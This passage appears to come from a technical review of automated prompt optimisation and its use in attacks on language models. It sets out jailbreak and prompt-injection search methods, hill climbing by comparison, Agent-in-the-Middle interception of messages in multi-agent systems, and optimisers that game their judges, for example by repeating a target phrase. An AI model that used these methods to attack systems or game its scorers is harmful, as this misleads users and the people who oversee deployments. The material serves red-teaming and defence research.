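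They traced the instruction to a batch in which the model answered "unknown" every time. The critic marked all the answers wrong and in one case supplied a definite answer to a puzzle that had none. The next model call turned this feedback into a general claim about the puzzles, and the rewrite added it to the prompt. When the search used true labels instead of a critic, the feedback had to allow for the occasional correct "unknown". The resulting prompts gave softer advice, which the model often failed to follow.

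The search therefore found a real improvement through a mistaken explanation. This is easy to explain if the search tries many instructions and some happen to work, but hard to explain if accurate feedback about each error steers it towards better prompts.

### Where feedback helped

Feedback can still be useful. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning brought no significant gain over the starting prompt. Asking the model to improve the prompt, also without any examples, helped on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. The three-step search beat this "improve" version on Multistep Arithmetic with both naive selection (p ≈ 0.00001) and validated selection (p = 0.0040), and on Web of Lies with naive selection (p ≈ 0.00001).

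The Web of Lies result may overstate how much the feedback helped, because the "improve" version that the feedback beat almost certainly did worse than the starting prompt on that task. A one-sided test of whether the "improve" version did better than the starting prompt gave p = 0.9995.

Pryzant and colleagues found that ProTeGi, the method that introduced the written "gradient", also beat a search without criticism by an average of 3.9%. That search generated the same number of new prompts per candidate but did not use the errors. Using the errors therefore seems to help, although the extra information could benefit the optimiser without acting like a gradient.

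### What five runs could not show

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Melcer and colleagues assumed a large effect, with averages 0.8 standard deviations apart. On that assumption, their comparisons of false with correct labels had a power of 0.79 with 30 naive runs per side, but only 0.12 with five validated runs per side, so a validated comparison would miss even an effect that large 88% of the time.

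The reason is the permutation test, which measures how unusual the observed split is among all the ways of dividing the results into two groups. Ten results can be divided into two labelled groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. Only the three most extreme splits could meet the 0.0125 threshold for the false-label comparisons.

In one set of comparisons, between critic-written evaluations and direct ones, Melcer and colleagues used a two-sided test that could not give a significant result at their threshold of 0.00625. With five runs on each side, the smallest p-value the test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079. On Web of Lies, the comparison for a critic that scored answers from 0 to 100 gave this minimum, which means that all five of its validated runs beat all five direct ones, but the result still could not count as significant.

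The finding that false labels are harmless therefore rests mainly on the naive runs, and even those could have missed a smaller effect. Melcer and colleagues also warn that results varied widely between runs, that they used one model and one implementation, and that results might differ on coding or tool-use tasks. Newer models may also give different results. Earlier work with older models found steady gains over many steps, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fairly complex prompt at the first step and improved little afterwards.

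### Sampling and selection

A search can make progress without any sense of direction, provided that it tries enough rewrites and keeps the best. If each rewrite has a probability q of being an improvement, and the rewrites are independent, the chance that at least one of n rewrites improves on the original is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each rewrite succeeds with probability q = 0.2, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, the same as for five tries of one attack. Useful advice would raise q. At q = 0.4, two rewrites give a 64% chance, nearly as good as five at q = 0.2. The value of feedback to an attacker is the number of queries it saves.

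The formula gives too favourable an estimate for two reasons. Rewrites that follow the same advice tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent. The search also has to identify the improvement, which is difficult if the score is noisy or wrong. In an exploratory test on searches that already used false training labels, adding false labels to the validation set worsened results on Multistep Arithmetic (p = 0.0238). The other five comparisons showed no significant loss, but each again had only five runs per condition.

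To examine selection more closely, Melcer and colleagues ran 40 naive searches on Web of Lies and 15 validated searches for each number of rewrites per round from one to five, all with critic-written feedback. Validation with five rewrites clearly beat naive search (p = 0.0014), but validation with one did not (p = 0.44). If validation worked mainly by rejecting bad rewrites, it should have helped even with one. They did not directly compare five rewrites with one, but accuracy tended to rise with the number of rewrites (Kendall's τ = 0.246, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one; p = 0.0025).

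This supports sampling plus selection, with some reservations. The 100-revision searches levelled off early despite having a hundred chances to find a better prompt, so Melcer and colleagues think bad revisions may sometimes matter too. And because all the rewrites came from written feedback, the experiment shows the value of having more rewrites but can't show whether the feedback made each one more likely to succeed.

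Other fields give mixed evidence on how far sampling can go. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) sampled many independent programs from a model and picked the best, which rivalled elaborate systems that evolve programs over many rounds. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite when a model had to design what a learning agent observes and what earns it a reward. On one grid-world task, 30 independent designs had an average success rate of 2.1%, and even the best of them fell far short of the 97% reached by the best design from an evolutionary loop. A plausible reason for the difference is that some problems need several improvements that build on each other, and a fresh sample has to get them all right at once. The loop combined feedback with selection, so its advantage doesn't prove that the feedback supplied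 a direction.

### A hint about direction

*Feedback Descent* (2025), a method that revises texts after pairwise comparisons, makes a weaker claim than the gradient hypothesis. It treats feedback as a rough, sometimes contradictory hint about which direction to revise in, with no guarantee of reaching the best result. In the formula, the hint only has to raise q.

Not all feedback contains such a hint. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, give the example of feedback on coffee. "Too hot" gives a direction, "the temperature is not quite right" identifies what to change but not which way, and a score does neither. They found that language models are especially good optimisers when they have directional feedback, but in their tests on mathematical functions they supplied the true derivative. An LLM optimiser attacking the quiz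 panel has no derivative to consult, so when it advises making the false claim about Venus sound more recent, it is guessing at a direction from the panel's reply.

The hint can be weak, as a harmless search that looks much like an attack shows. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model edit a text until a classifier changed its label, for example from a positive film review to a negative one, giving the model feedback after each failed attempt. As a control, they told the model that randomly chosen words were the important ones. The table shows how often the small model OLMo2-7B changed the label.

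| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Logic, first sentence edited | Logic, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Written criticism | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| Classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |

Random words averaged 80.0% over the four columns, written criticism 78.2%, and no feedback 74.8%. These averages support Wang, Wang and Feldhus's conclusion that feedback generally helps, but much of the benefit in this model may come from being prompted to try something different. A stronger model might make better use of the criticism.

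### What carries over to attacks

Melcer and colleagues improved prompts for ordinary questions and did not test attacks. Their criticism of the gradient analogy still applies to attacks that use the same procedure and call its feedback a gradient, because the name is not evidence that the feedback behaves like one. Their specific findings apply less directly to attacks.

The evidence is strongest that trying several rewrites helps. In TAP, writing several variations per round raised the success rate more than pruning did. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) swapped parts among five multi-turn attacks under fixed budgets. The part that writes the messages accounted for most of the variation in success, while revising failed messages brought moderate gains. Repeated random runs of one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as a list of different strategies. However, the two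 strongest message writers adapted to the target's earlier replies, so these results do not show that an attacker can ignore those replies.

Good selection cannot make up for poor proposals either. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), random mutation did worse than a model trained to write injected text under the same scoring rule, particularly against more robust targets. *IterInject* (2026) tests the effects of the starting text and of revision separately in attacks on tool-using agents. On one measure, a prepared starting text alone succeeded in 24.2% of cases, revising a plain text in 18.3%, and revising a prepared text in 66.7%. Showing the optimiser the full history of attempts raised this only to 69.2%. Revision seems most useful when the search is already close to something that works.

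We have to infer how false labels would affect an attack. The attacker chooses "Venus" as the goal, so that label cannot be wrong. The nearest equivalent is a judge that misreads the panel's replies, which could do more damage than a false training label because the judge often determines both which candidates survive and what feedback is given. Overfitting matters less to an attacker who needs only one input to work on one question, although it would matter if the input had to work on other questions or systems.

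The "unknown" prompt also suggests that an optimiser can succeed while giving the wrong reason for its success. A developer who fixes only the weakness described in the optimiser's notes may therefore leave the real one in place.

There is one small direct test of disordered feedback in an attack. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) rank attempts by a numerical loss and have a language model explain why the better ones worked. They reran the attack on ten tasks where it had succeeded. It succeeded again on five with the ranking reversed and on four with it shuffled.

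The order of the attempts therefore seems to matter, but less than these figures suggest. The researchers chose tasks that had already succeeded, so the correct order scored ten out of ten by construction, and a second run with that order might have failed on some. The result also doesn't look much like a gradient. Reversing a gradient should lead away from the goal and do worse than a random direction, but the reversed order did about as well as the shuffled one. Sabbaghi and colleagues suspect that the feedback model still gave extra weight to the last attempt it read, which in the reversed order was the best one.

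They also measured whether feedback made the attacker model more likely to produce the better of its earlier attempts. Over 100 rounds, feedback roughly had this effect, which is some evidence that it provides a useful direction. Both experiments targeted single models and required loss values, which an attacker who sees only text does not have. No one appears to have published a test of shuffled or false feedback in an attack on a multi-agent system.

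## Scoring attempts when only text comes back

A search that writes several candidates and keeps the best has to score them. When the attacker sees only text, the score needs to separate attempts that nearly worked from those that came nowhere close, and the attacker needs enough trials to trust it.

### Why success or failure is not enough

If each candidate has a 1% chance of making the quiz panel answer "Venus", there is an 82% chance that none in a batch of 20 succeeds. A judge that records only success or failure then gives all 20 a zero, and the selection step has to pick at random. Nasr and colleagues avoided pass/fail scores in their search attack for this reason. A single success is also weak evidence, because a candidate that works only 5% of the time can succeed on its first run.

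One remedy is to count successes over many situations. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompt injections that get past an agent's defences. The attacker plants a text where different users' agents will read it, and scores it by the number of user requests in which the agent does what the attacker wants. If ten differently worded questions lead the quiz panel to a planted page and the panel answers "Venus" to three of them, the page scores 3. The attacker needs to observe only the successes, for example by counting the payments that reach their account. A text that fails on every request still scores zero, so AutoDojo starts from existing attacks that work somewhere.

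### Graded scores and comparisons

A judge can also grade failed attempts. In the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, a critic model scored the target's output from 1 to 10, and the optimiser received both the score and the written feedback. An attacker who could see the panel's internal messages could also give partial credit for how far the false claim travelled, but would then have to work out which agent stopped it.

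A grade measures how close a reply looks to the goal, not how likely the candidate is to reach it. A candidate that always leaves the panel undecided may score 6 every time and never produce "Venus", while one that usually scores 0 may produce it on one run in ten. More detailed feedback doesn't always help. Ma and colleagues added a defence's internal scores and warnings to the optimiser's feedback and found the extra information not particularly useful. They did not repeat their searches to measure variation between runs, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

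Another option is to compare candidates with each other. In *Learning to Inject*, a second model compares each new text from the attack-writing model with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective, so two failures can receive different scores. The second model predicts this from the wording alone, without seeing how the target responded. The comparisons raised the success rate from 25.0% to 36.6% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 95.1% to 97.7% against the easier GPT-4.1-nano, probably because successes there were common enough to guide the training without them.

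### Asking the target how confident it is

The attacker might get a score by asking the target how confident it is. The score's usefulness depends partly on confidence calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Domain calibration is unrelated, and means adjusting the optimiser prompt to one kind of task, system and goal.

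Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than the probabilities it assigns to its tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one is better calibrated can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that stated confidence also shifts with the wording of the request, though less in larger models.

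Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, tested whether a model's stated confidence could guide an attack. They used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images, so they could check its answers against its true output scores. While an attack guided by the true scores gradually altered a picture of a dog, they asked the model at each step to rate its confidence that the picture contained a dog. Nearly all the answers were 0, 5 or 95, so a search that relied on them would not detect small improvements.

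The model did much better when asked which of two versions of the picture was less likely to contain a dog. It wrongly chose the new version only when the true scores were close. It more often rejected a new version that was better, but that only slows the search.

*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) suggests a reason for the difference. A model that has seen no examples of how to rate its confidence may struggle to tell 85% from 90%, whereas a comparison gives it a reference point. A search also only needs to rank candidates in the right order. A model that always stated half its real confidence would be badly calibrated, but an attacker could still use its numbers to tell which of two candidates was better.

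### Hill climbing by comparison

Zhang and colleagues built a search on these comparisons:

1. Make a small random change to the current input.
2. Ask the target which version is closer to the attacker's goal.
3. Keep the new version if the target picks it, and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat until the input works or the query budget runs out.

This is hill climbing, in which each accepted change should improve the attack. The target replaces the judge, and random changes replace the LLM optimiser. Zhang and colleagues tried the method in three settings. They altered pictures so that a model no longer recognised the object, added text to a planted instruction so that a model with tools would follow it, and added text to a harmful request so that a model would comply.

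| Setting | Test cases | Models | Success before search | Success after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | 57 | 10 | 0% | 5.3–50.8% |
| Prompt injection | 56 | 5 | 23.2–42.1% | 55.4–87.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 50 | 6 | 0–54% | 40–100% |

The average number of queries ranged from about 5 to 450 across the experiments. The budget was 1,000 queries for pictures and 200 for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks took between 4.9 and 79.3 queries on average, depending on the model.

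For prompt injection, searches that used comparisons worked about as well as searches that used token probabilities. Their success rates were 87.5% and 85.7%, respectively, on GPT-4o mini, and 75.0% and 76.8% on GPT-4o. Comparisons worked much less well for pictures, where a search that used them succeeded 21.0% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, against 96.5% for a search that used the true scores. Starting the search from pictures prepared on surrogate models helped. These pictures fooled Claude Opus 4 in 31.6% of cases on their own, and the search raised this to 64.9%.

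The jailbreak results also depend partly on the search's starting point, a set of templates that earlier researchers had designed for particular models. When the search began with random text instead, success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are better at making comparisons, which makes them easier to attack in this way. Their clearest evidence is from the Qwen family, where the attack's success rate on pictures rose from 5.3% to 21.0% to 47.4% as the models grew from 3 to 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the two. The pattern is weaker in other families. The two Llama models had similar rates (26.3% and 28.1%), and the small Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to fool than Claude Opus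 4 (45.6% against 26.3%). The success rate also depends on how easily altered pictures mislead a model, so it is an imperfect measure of how well the model makes comparisons.

All the targets were single models. With the quiz panel, an attacker who plants a web page cannot ask for a comparison. An attacker who can ask gets the spokesperson's opinion, but may need to convince the checker of the false claim instead.

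### How many runs a success rate needs

When a target's answers vary from run to run, the attacker can estimate each candidate's success rate by repeating it. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks. They sent each one 50 times to a target that also ran on GPT-4o, with a new random seed each time. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while another group succeeded fairly often.

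The researchers then looked for pairs of attacks with similar meanings but very different success rates, and showed these to an optimiser based on OPRO. The optimiser wrote ten possible additions to the attack-writing model's instructions, and the researchers kept the one with the highest average success rate. In a second version, they formed the pairs from attacks that had succeeded or failed on a single try. Both versions produced better attacks than the original instructions, but the one that used repeated trials helped more.

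A single try is a poor guide to how well an attack works because the result depends partly on luck. If two attacks each work 30% of the time and each is tried once, one will succeed and the other will fail in 42% of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The optimiser then looks for an explanation in their wording, even though the attacks are equally effective. The experiment used one model in every role, so the size of the benefit could differ in other setups.

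If a candidate's true success rate is p and the attacker runs it n times, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.3, the standard error is 0.145 with 10 runs and 0.065 with 50, so five times as many runs only roughly double the precision. A rival candidate with a true rate of 0.5 is ahead by about one standard error of the difference when each candidate has 10 runs, and by about two when each has 50.

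Repeated runs can also make comparisons unfair when one attack gets more tries than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examine a study that reported 89% success for an attack that only varied the target's sampling settings, against 31% for GCG. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 replies per request, and GCG on a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in another study had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

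### The winner may only be the luckiest

Keeping only the candidate with the best score makes chance errors worse. Suppose an attacker tests 20 candidates 10 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 0.3. The chance that a given candidate shows six or more successes is 4.7%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰ ≈ 0.62

On average, the best of the 20 candidates scores 5.8 successes out of 10, almost twice its true rate. This error is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. With 50 runs per candidate, the chance that any of them reaches 60% falls to about 0.02%, but the test takes 1,000 queries instead of 200. Testing all 20 ten times each and then running the winner 50 more times takes only 250. The final estimate must exclude the winner's first ten results, because they are the reason it was chosen.

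In practice some candidates really are better, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard model to estimate how much. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates and e is the standard error of each measurement, the genuine share of a candidate's lead over the average is about

s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 0.1 and 10 runs per candidate, the share is 0.32, so a candidate that scores 0.6 when the average is 0.3 has an expected true rate of about 0.4. With 50 runs per candidate, the share rises to 0.70 and the expected rate to about 0.51.

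Hu and Tang measured the bias in ordinary prompt improvement. When a search reused the same 16 questions to choose between prompts, the final prompt's score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA also appeared to gain 18.8 points with 16 questions on a task of sorting customers' messages to a bank, but the real gain was 1.2.

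Using more questions did not improve GEPA's real gains, because the smaller set left enough budget for about ten times as much searching. An attacker may therefore be better off accepting noisy scores and trying more candidates. Anyone who reports a success rate still needs to measure it on fresh trials. In Hu and Tang's own search loops with 16 questions, testing the first and last prompts on 64 new questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

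### When the search exploits the judge

Repeating a trial can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the scoring rule looked for. A judge that looked for "Venus" in the quiz panel's reply would likewise accept "Mercury, not Venus".

How far to trust a positive verdict depends on how common real successes are. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the chance that the judge flags a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a failure. The share of positive verdicts that are correct, called precision, is

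πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* estimates that common pattern-matching rules detect about 90% of successful attempts (η ≈ 0.9) and wrongly mark about 30% of failed ones as successes (φ ≈ 0.3). If 10% of attempts succeed, only 25% of the positive verdicts are correct. Detecting every success would raise this to only 27%, while cutting φ to 0.03 would raise it to 77%.

A search makes false positives more likely because it continues until the judge reports a success. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, there is a 64% chance that it will mark at least one of 20 failures as a success. The optimiser may also learn which features raise the score, whether or not the attack works. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make a model output a fixed phrase, and scored each attempt by how likely the model was to produce that phrase. The attacker learned to repeat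 the phrase many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue a repetition. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o, used as a judge, marked even answers containing only punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 jailbreak replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. An attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request looked strongest against one small model, but became the weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In several attacks, human raters did not find later replies clearly more harmful than earlier ones.

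The paper also found that four other judges did little better than chance. The cases were hard, since every reply had already convinced one judge and the obvious refusals were gone. Judges would probably do better on a normal mix of replies.

### Checking the judge

A held-out judge, which the search has never used, can catch candidates that exploit quirks of the judge used in the search, but not mistakes that both judges make. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. On replies that all the other judges had misjudged, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. A panel can still reveal disagreements that a single judge can't. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses three judges and a fourth model to settle ties, because a lenient judge misses real failures of the target and a strict one reports false ones.

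People can correct shared mistakes if they check reported failures as well as reported successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for candidates that had exploited the scoring. Checking only reported successes finds false positives but not missed successes, which can be more common. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts reviewed 270 replies and found that the judge had missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10.

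Judges do better when they can see what the target did. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, gave its judge records of the agents' actions. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs, and all four disagreements were false positives. A statistical test found no significant bias (p = 0.125), but 0.125 is the lowest p-value the test can give with only four disagreements.

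If human checks show the judge's error rates, a tester can correct the overall success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = ηα + φ(1 − α)

where α is the true rate. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One measured rate is 0.60 and the other is 0.46, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems. For the first, η = 0.9 and φ = 0.3, and solving for α recovers the true rate of 0.5. The tester needs separate error rates for each target and each attack, since both affect the kind of text the judge has to read.

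A tester can avoid most of these errors by having the quiz panel give its final answer as a single letter. A fixed rule can then read the letter and count the successes, while the search can still use a graded judge to choose between failed candidates.

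## Passing feedback through several agents

A single-letter answer from the quiz panel shows whether an attempt failed, but not why. In a chain, the false claim about Venus has to pass through the researcher, the checker and the spokesperson, and any of them may drop it.

Suppose the claim survives the researcher with probability 0.9. If it gets that far, it survives the checker with probability 0.7, and then the spokesperson with probability 0.8. It reaches the panel's answer with probability

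0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

or about half the time. In 100 runs, the researcher would drop about 10 claims, the checker 27 and the spokesperson 13. An attacker who saw only the answers would count about 50 successes, and would count just as many if the checker and the spokesperson swapped their probabilities.

Credit assignment means working out which agent or step caused the final result. It is useful to an attacker because some improvements help much more than others. A rewrite that always got past the checker would raise the success rate from 50% to 72%, while one that always got past the researcher would raise it only to 56%. The smaller gain is also much harder to detect from outside. The attacker would need about 40 runs each of the old and new versions for the larger gain to reach two standard errors, and about 630 of each for the smaller one.

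### Attacks that fail between agents

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tried two existing attacks on single agents that operate a computer, and then on three multi-agent systems. The attacks succeeded between 36.7% and 76.7% of the time against the single agents, depending on the attack and the model, but never against the multi-agent systems. In one of those systems, a malicious pop-up got its instructions into the web-browsing agent, but they did not reach the agents further along.

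The single-agent and multi-agent results are not fully comparable because the attacks had different goals. An attack on a single agent succeeded if the agent clicked a pop-up or gave a wrong output, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to cause a harmful action such as deleting a file. The harder goal may explain part of the drop to zero.

Liang and colleagues then built an attack that plans a route through the agents. The attacker can send questions through the system's public interface, read the final answers, and place content where one of the agents will find it. A language model infers the agents' roles and connections from the answers. The attack succeeded 40% to 78% of the time across three frameworks and five arrangements of agents, so keeping the arrangement secret gave little protection.

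To choose a route, the attack uses a simple model of how a false claim spreads. Each agent has a contamination value between 0 (clean) and 1, and the influence on an agent in one step is

(average contamination of the agents it hears from)ᵖ

where p is greater than 1, so that weak contamination fades. With p = 1.4, an agent that hears only from one fully contaminated agent receives an influence of 1. If it also hears from one clean agent, the influence falls to 0.38, and with three clean agents it falls to 0.14. In a chain, every agent has a single source, so nothing dilutes the claim. The formula assumes this dilution, but experiments on real arrangements partly support it.

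### Agent-in-the-Middle

Agent-in-the-Middle is the attack by He and colleagues that shifted multiple-choice answers by four letters. The attacker knows only the system's task and intercepts the messages sent to one agent, the victim. The attacker can alter those messages, but not the agents, the messages between other agents, or any tools or databases.

An external language model serves as the LLM optimiser. In round t it writes a new instruction for the victim:

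Iᵗ = A(Iᵗ⁻¹, Mᵗ, G)

Here A is the external model, Iᵗ⁻¹ is its previous instruction, Mᵗ is the set of messages it has just intercepted on their way to the victim, and G is the attacker's goal. The model first assesses how far the previous instruction advanced the goal, then revises the instruction. He and colleagues call this step reflection.

Unlike the six-step loop described earlier, this search has no separate judge, numerical score or selection among candidates. Each instruction goes straight into the running system, so the attacker cannot discard a bad one after testing it. The external model also works without the panel's final answer.

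How much the intercepted messages reveal depends on how the agents are connected. Suppose the victim is the checker. In a fully connected panel, the researcher reads the checker's reply and responds to it, so the next message to the checker may show whether the false claim was accepted. In a chain, the researcher never receives the checker's reply, so its messages contain no evidence about the effect of the last instruction. The chain in these experiments also seems to pass each question along only once, so there would be no second round for reflection to improve.

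Reflection should therefore help least in a chain. But on multiple-choice questions the attack worked best in a chain, which suggests that its success depended more on the chain's weakness than on the feedback. The table shows the success rates for three goals: a shifted answer, an extra function in finished code, and a refusal to help.

| Goal and task | Framework | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random links |
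|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted answer, biology | AutoGen | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Shifted answer, biology | Camel | 81.7% | 48.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Shifted answer, physics | AutoGen | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Shifted answer, physics | Camel | 77.4% | 52.3% | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Extra function, HumanEval code | AutoGen | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Extra function, HumanEval code | Camel | 97.6% | 94.7% | 96.2% | 76.5% |
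| Refusal, biology | AutoGen | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, biology | Camel | 98.4% | 93.3% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

As in the earlier results, the arrangement mattered much more for shifted answers than for code. Refusals were easy to cause in every arrangement, perhaps because the attacker only has to stop the discussion.

Some of these figures conflict with others in the same paper. The main results for Camel on biology questions are 48.7% in the tree and 68.2% in the fully connected group, but two later sets of results swap these numbers. This makes the tree and the fully connected group hard to rank in Camel, although the chain has the highest rate on biology questions either way. For AutoGen on HumanEval, the tree's rate is 90.4% in one place and 97.4% in another.

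The experiments also do not show how much reflection contributes. He et al. did not compare their attack with others because they knew of no benchmark for attacks on communication. They varied the victim's position, the models, and the persuasiveness of the optimiser prompt, but did not run the attack without reflection. A natural control would have been to send the victim the same instruction in every round.

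In the persuasiveness test, success depended heavily on the researchers' own writing, and reflection evidently could not make up for a weak starting prompt. The researchers wrote three versions of the optimiser prompt, with increasing expertise, evidence and firmness. On biology questions in AutoGen, success rose from 19.5% with the weakest version to 40.7% with the strongest when the agents were arranged in a tree, and from 13.6% to 43.9% when they were fully connected.

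### Arrangement and position

The four arrangements differ in more than how their agents are connected. The chain has three agents, with the victim in the middle. The tree has six agents, and the victim is one of the four at the bottom. The fully connected group has three agents and a separate model that reads the discussion and decides the answer.

Success depended heavily on which agent was attacked. On biology questions in AutoGen, attacking a parent in the tree instead of a child raised the success rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the fully connected group, attacking the third speaker instead of the second raised it from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the rate in the chain. Extra connections give little protection if the attacker controls the messages the last speaker receives.

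*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found a similar effect in networks of six agents. In a star network, one central agent exchanges messages with five others, which do not message each other. An attacker at the centre succeeded 65% of the time, the highest rate of any arrangement, and one at the edge succeeded 24% of the time, the lowest, averaged over six families of models, two datasets and several styles of agent. In a fully connected network, the rate was 33%.

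Whether an attacker does better by intercepting an earlier or a later agent depends on the system. In MetaGPT, a software-writing system whose agents form a chain, He and colleagues intercepted the architect's messages and got the attacker's function added on 98.3% of HumanEval problems. The rate was 75.7% when they intercepted messages from the engineer, who comes later in the chain. In ChatDev, a similar system, intercepting the chief executive's or chief product officer's messages never worked, but intercepting the programmer's worked 60% to 69% of the time. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, so an agent limited to discussing what kind of product to build cannot add the attacker's code.

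An attack's success also depends on which agents hold which information. Li and colleagues tested a customer-service system in which each agent sees only the records its role requires. Tampering with a single channel succeeded about 35% of the time on average in a chain and 10% in a fully connected system. When the agents debated a question that all of them could read, the average was at most 7%, because they could check a suspicious message against the question.

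The diagram of connections doesn't show well which channels matter. When Li and colleagues ranked the customer-service channels only by their place in the diagram, the top tenth accounted for 16.9% of successful attacks, barely more than the 15.5% for channels picked at random. They then ran the system on ordinary tasks, removing one channel at a time or replacing its messages with empty filler, and measured how far accuracy fell. When they added these results to the ranking, the top tenth accounted for 33.9%, close to the best possible 39.6%. The tests can be run without an attack, but only by someone who controls the system's internal messages.

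### How developers find the agent to change

Developers who improve the prompts of a multi-agent system face the same credit assignment problem as attackers, but they can inspect and rerun every part of the system. In *AgentGrad*, Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026) use this access to change one agent at a time.

Suppose the panel has answered "Venus" and its developer wants "Mercury". AgentGrad adds a hint, built from the correct answer, to the spokesperson's prompt and runs that agent again. If the panel now answers correctly, AgentGrad selects the spokesperson as the agent to change. If not, it gives the hint to the checker instead, and then to the researcher. Working from last to first requires fewer model calls, because the method can reuse the outputs of the agents before the one it is testing.

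AgentGrad then has two outputs from the selected agent for the same input, one with the hint and one without. A language model compares them and writes advice on changing the prompt so that the agent produces the better output without a hint. If no single hint fixes a failure, AgentGrad sets it aside until the next round.

This procedure finds an agent whose correction is enough to fix the failure, but that agent may not have caused it. If the researcher looked up the wrong planet, a spokesperson with a strong enough hint could still say "Mercury". AgentGrad would then select the spokesperson and never test the researcher. Even so, Chu and colleagues report the best results on five benchmarks, with 2.5 times less optimisation time and 21.8% lower cost on average than the next-best methods.

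In *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a workflow's code and prompts, then studies records of successful runs to describe how each step's output affects the final result. For a failed run, another model call writes one criticism of the final output, and a further call uses the descriptions to turn that criticism into advice for each step. TextGrad instead passes criticism backwards from one step to the next, which Zhao and colleagues argue can distort or weaken it.

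The full ADOPT method reached an accuracy of 0.69 on HotPotQA, which has questions that require several documents, and 0.71 on HoVer, a fact-checking task. Without the influence estimates, which show where to make changes, these figures dropped to 0.64 and 0.67. They dropped slightly further, to 0.62 and 0.66, when the researchers instead removed the stage that tests combinations of new prompts on the whole pipeline.

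ADOPT also gives a larger share of its budget to the steps that contribute most, as measured by the Shapley value. This is the average gain from improving one step, taken over the different orders in which the steps could be improved. Suppose a two-step pipeline has an accuracy of 0.50 with its old prompts, 0.60 with a new first prompt, 0.52 with a new second prompt and 0.70 with both. The first step's value is

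½ × [(0.60 − 0.50) + (0.70 − 0.52)] = 0.14

and the second's is 0.06. Together they account for the whole gain of 0.20. ADOPT approximates these values from combinations it has already tested, so it needs no extra runs.

When Zhao and colleagues removed this budget rule, accuracy hardly changed, but the search's token use rose from 5.5 million to 8.6 million on HotPotQA and from 43.3 million to 62.3 million on HoVer. An attacker with a small query budget would value a similar saving, but could not calculate it without swapping the prompts of individual steps.

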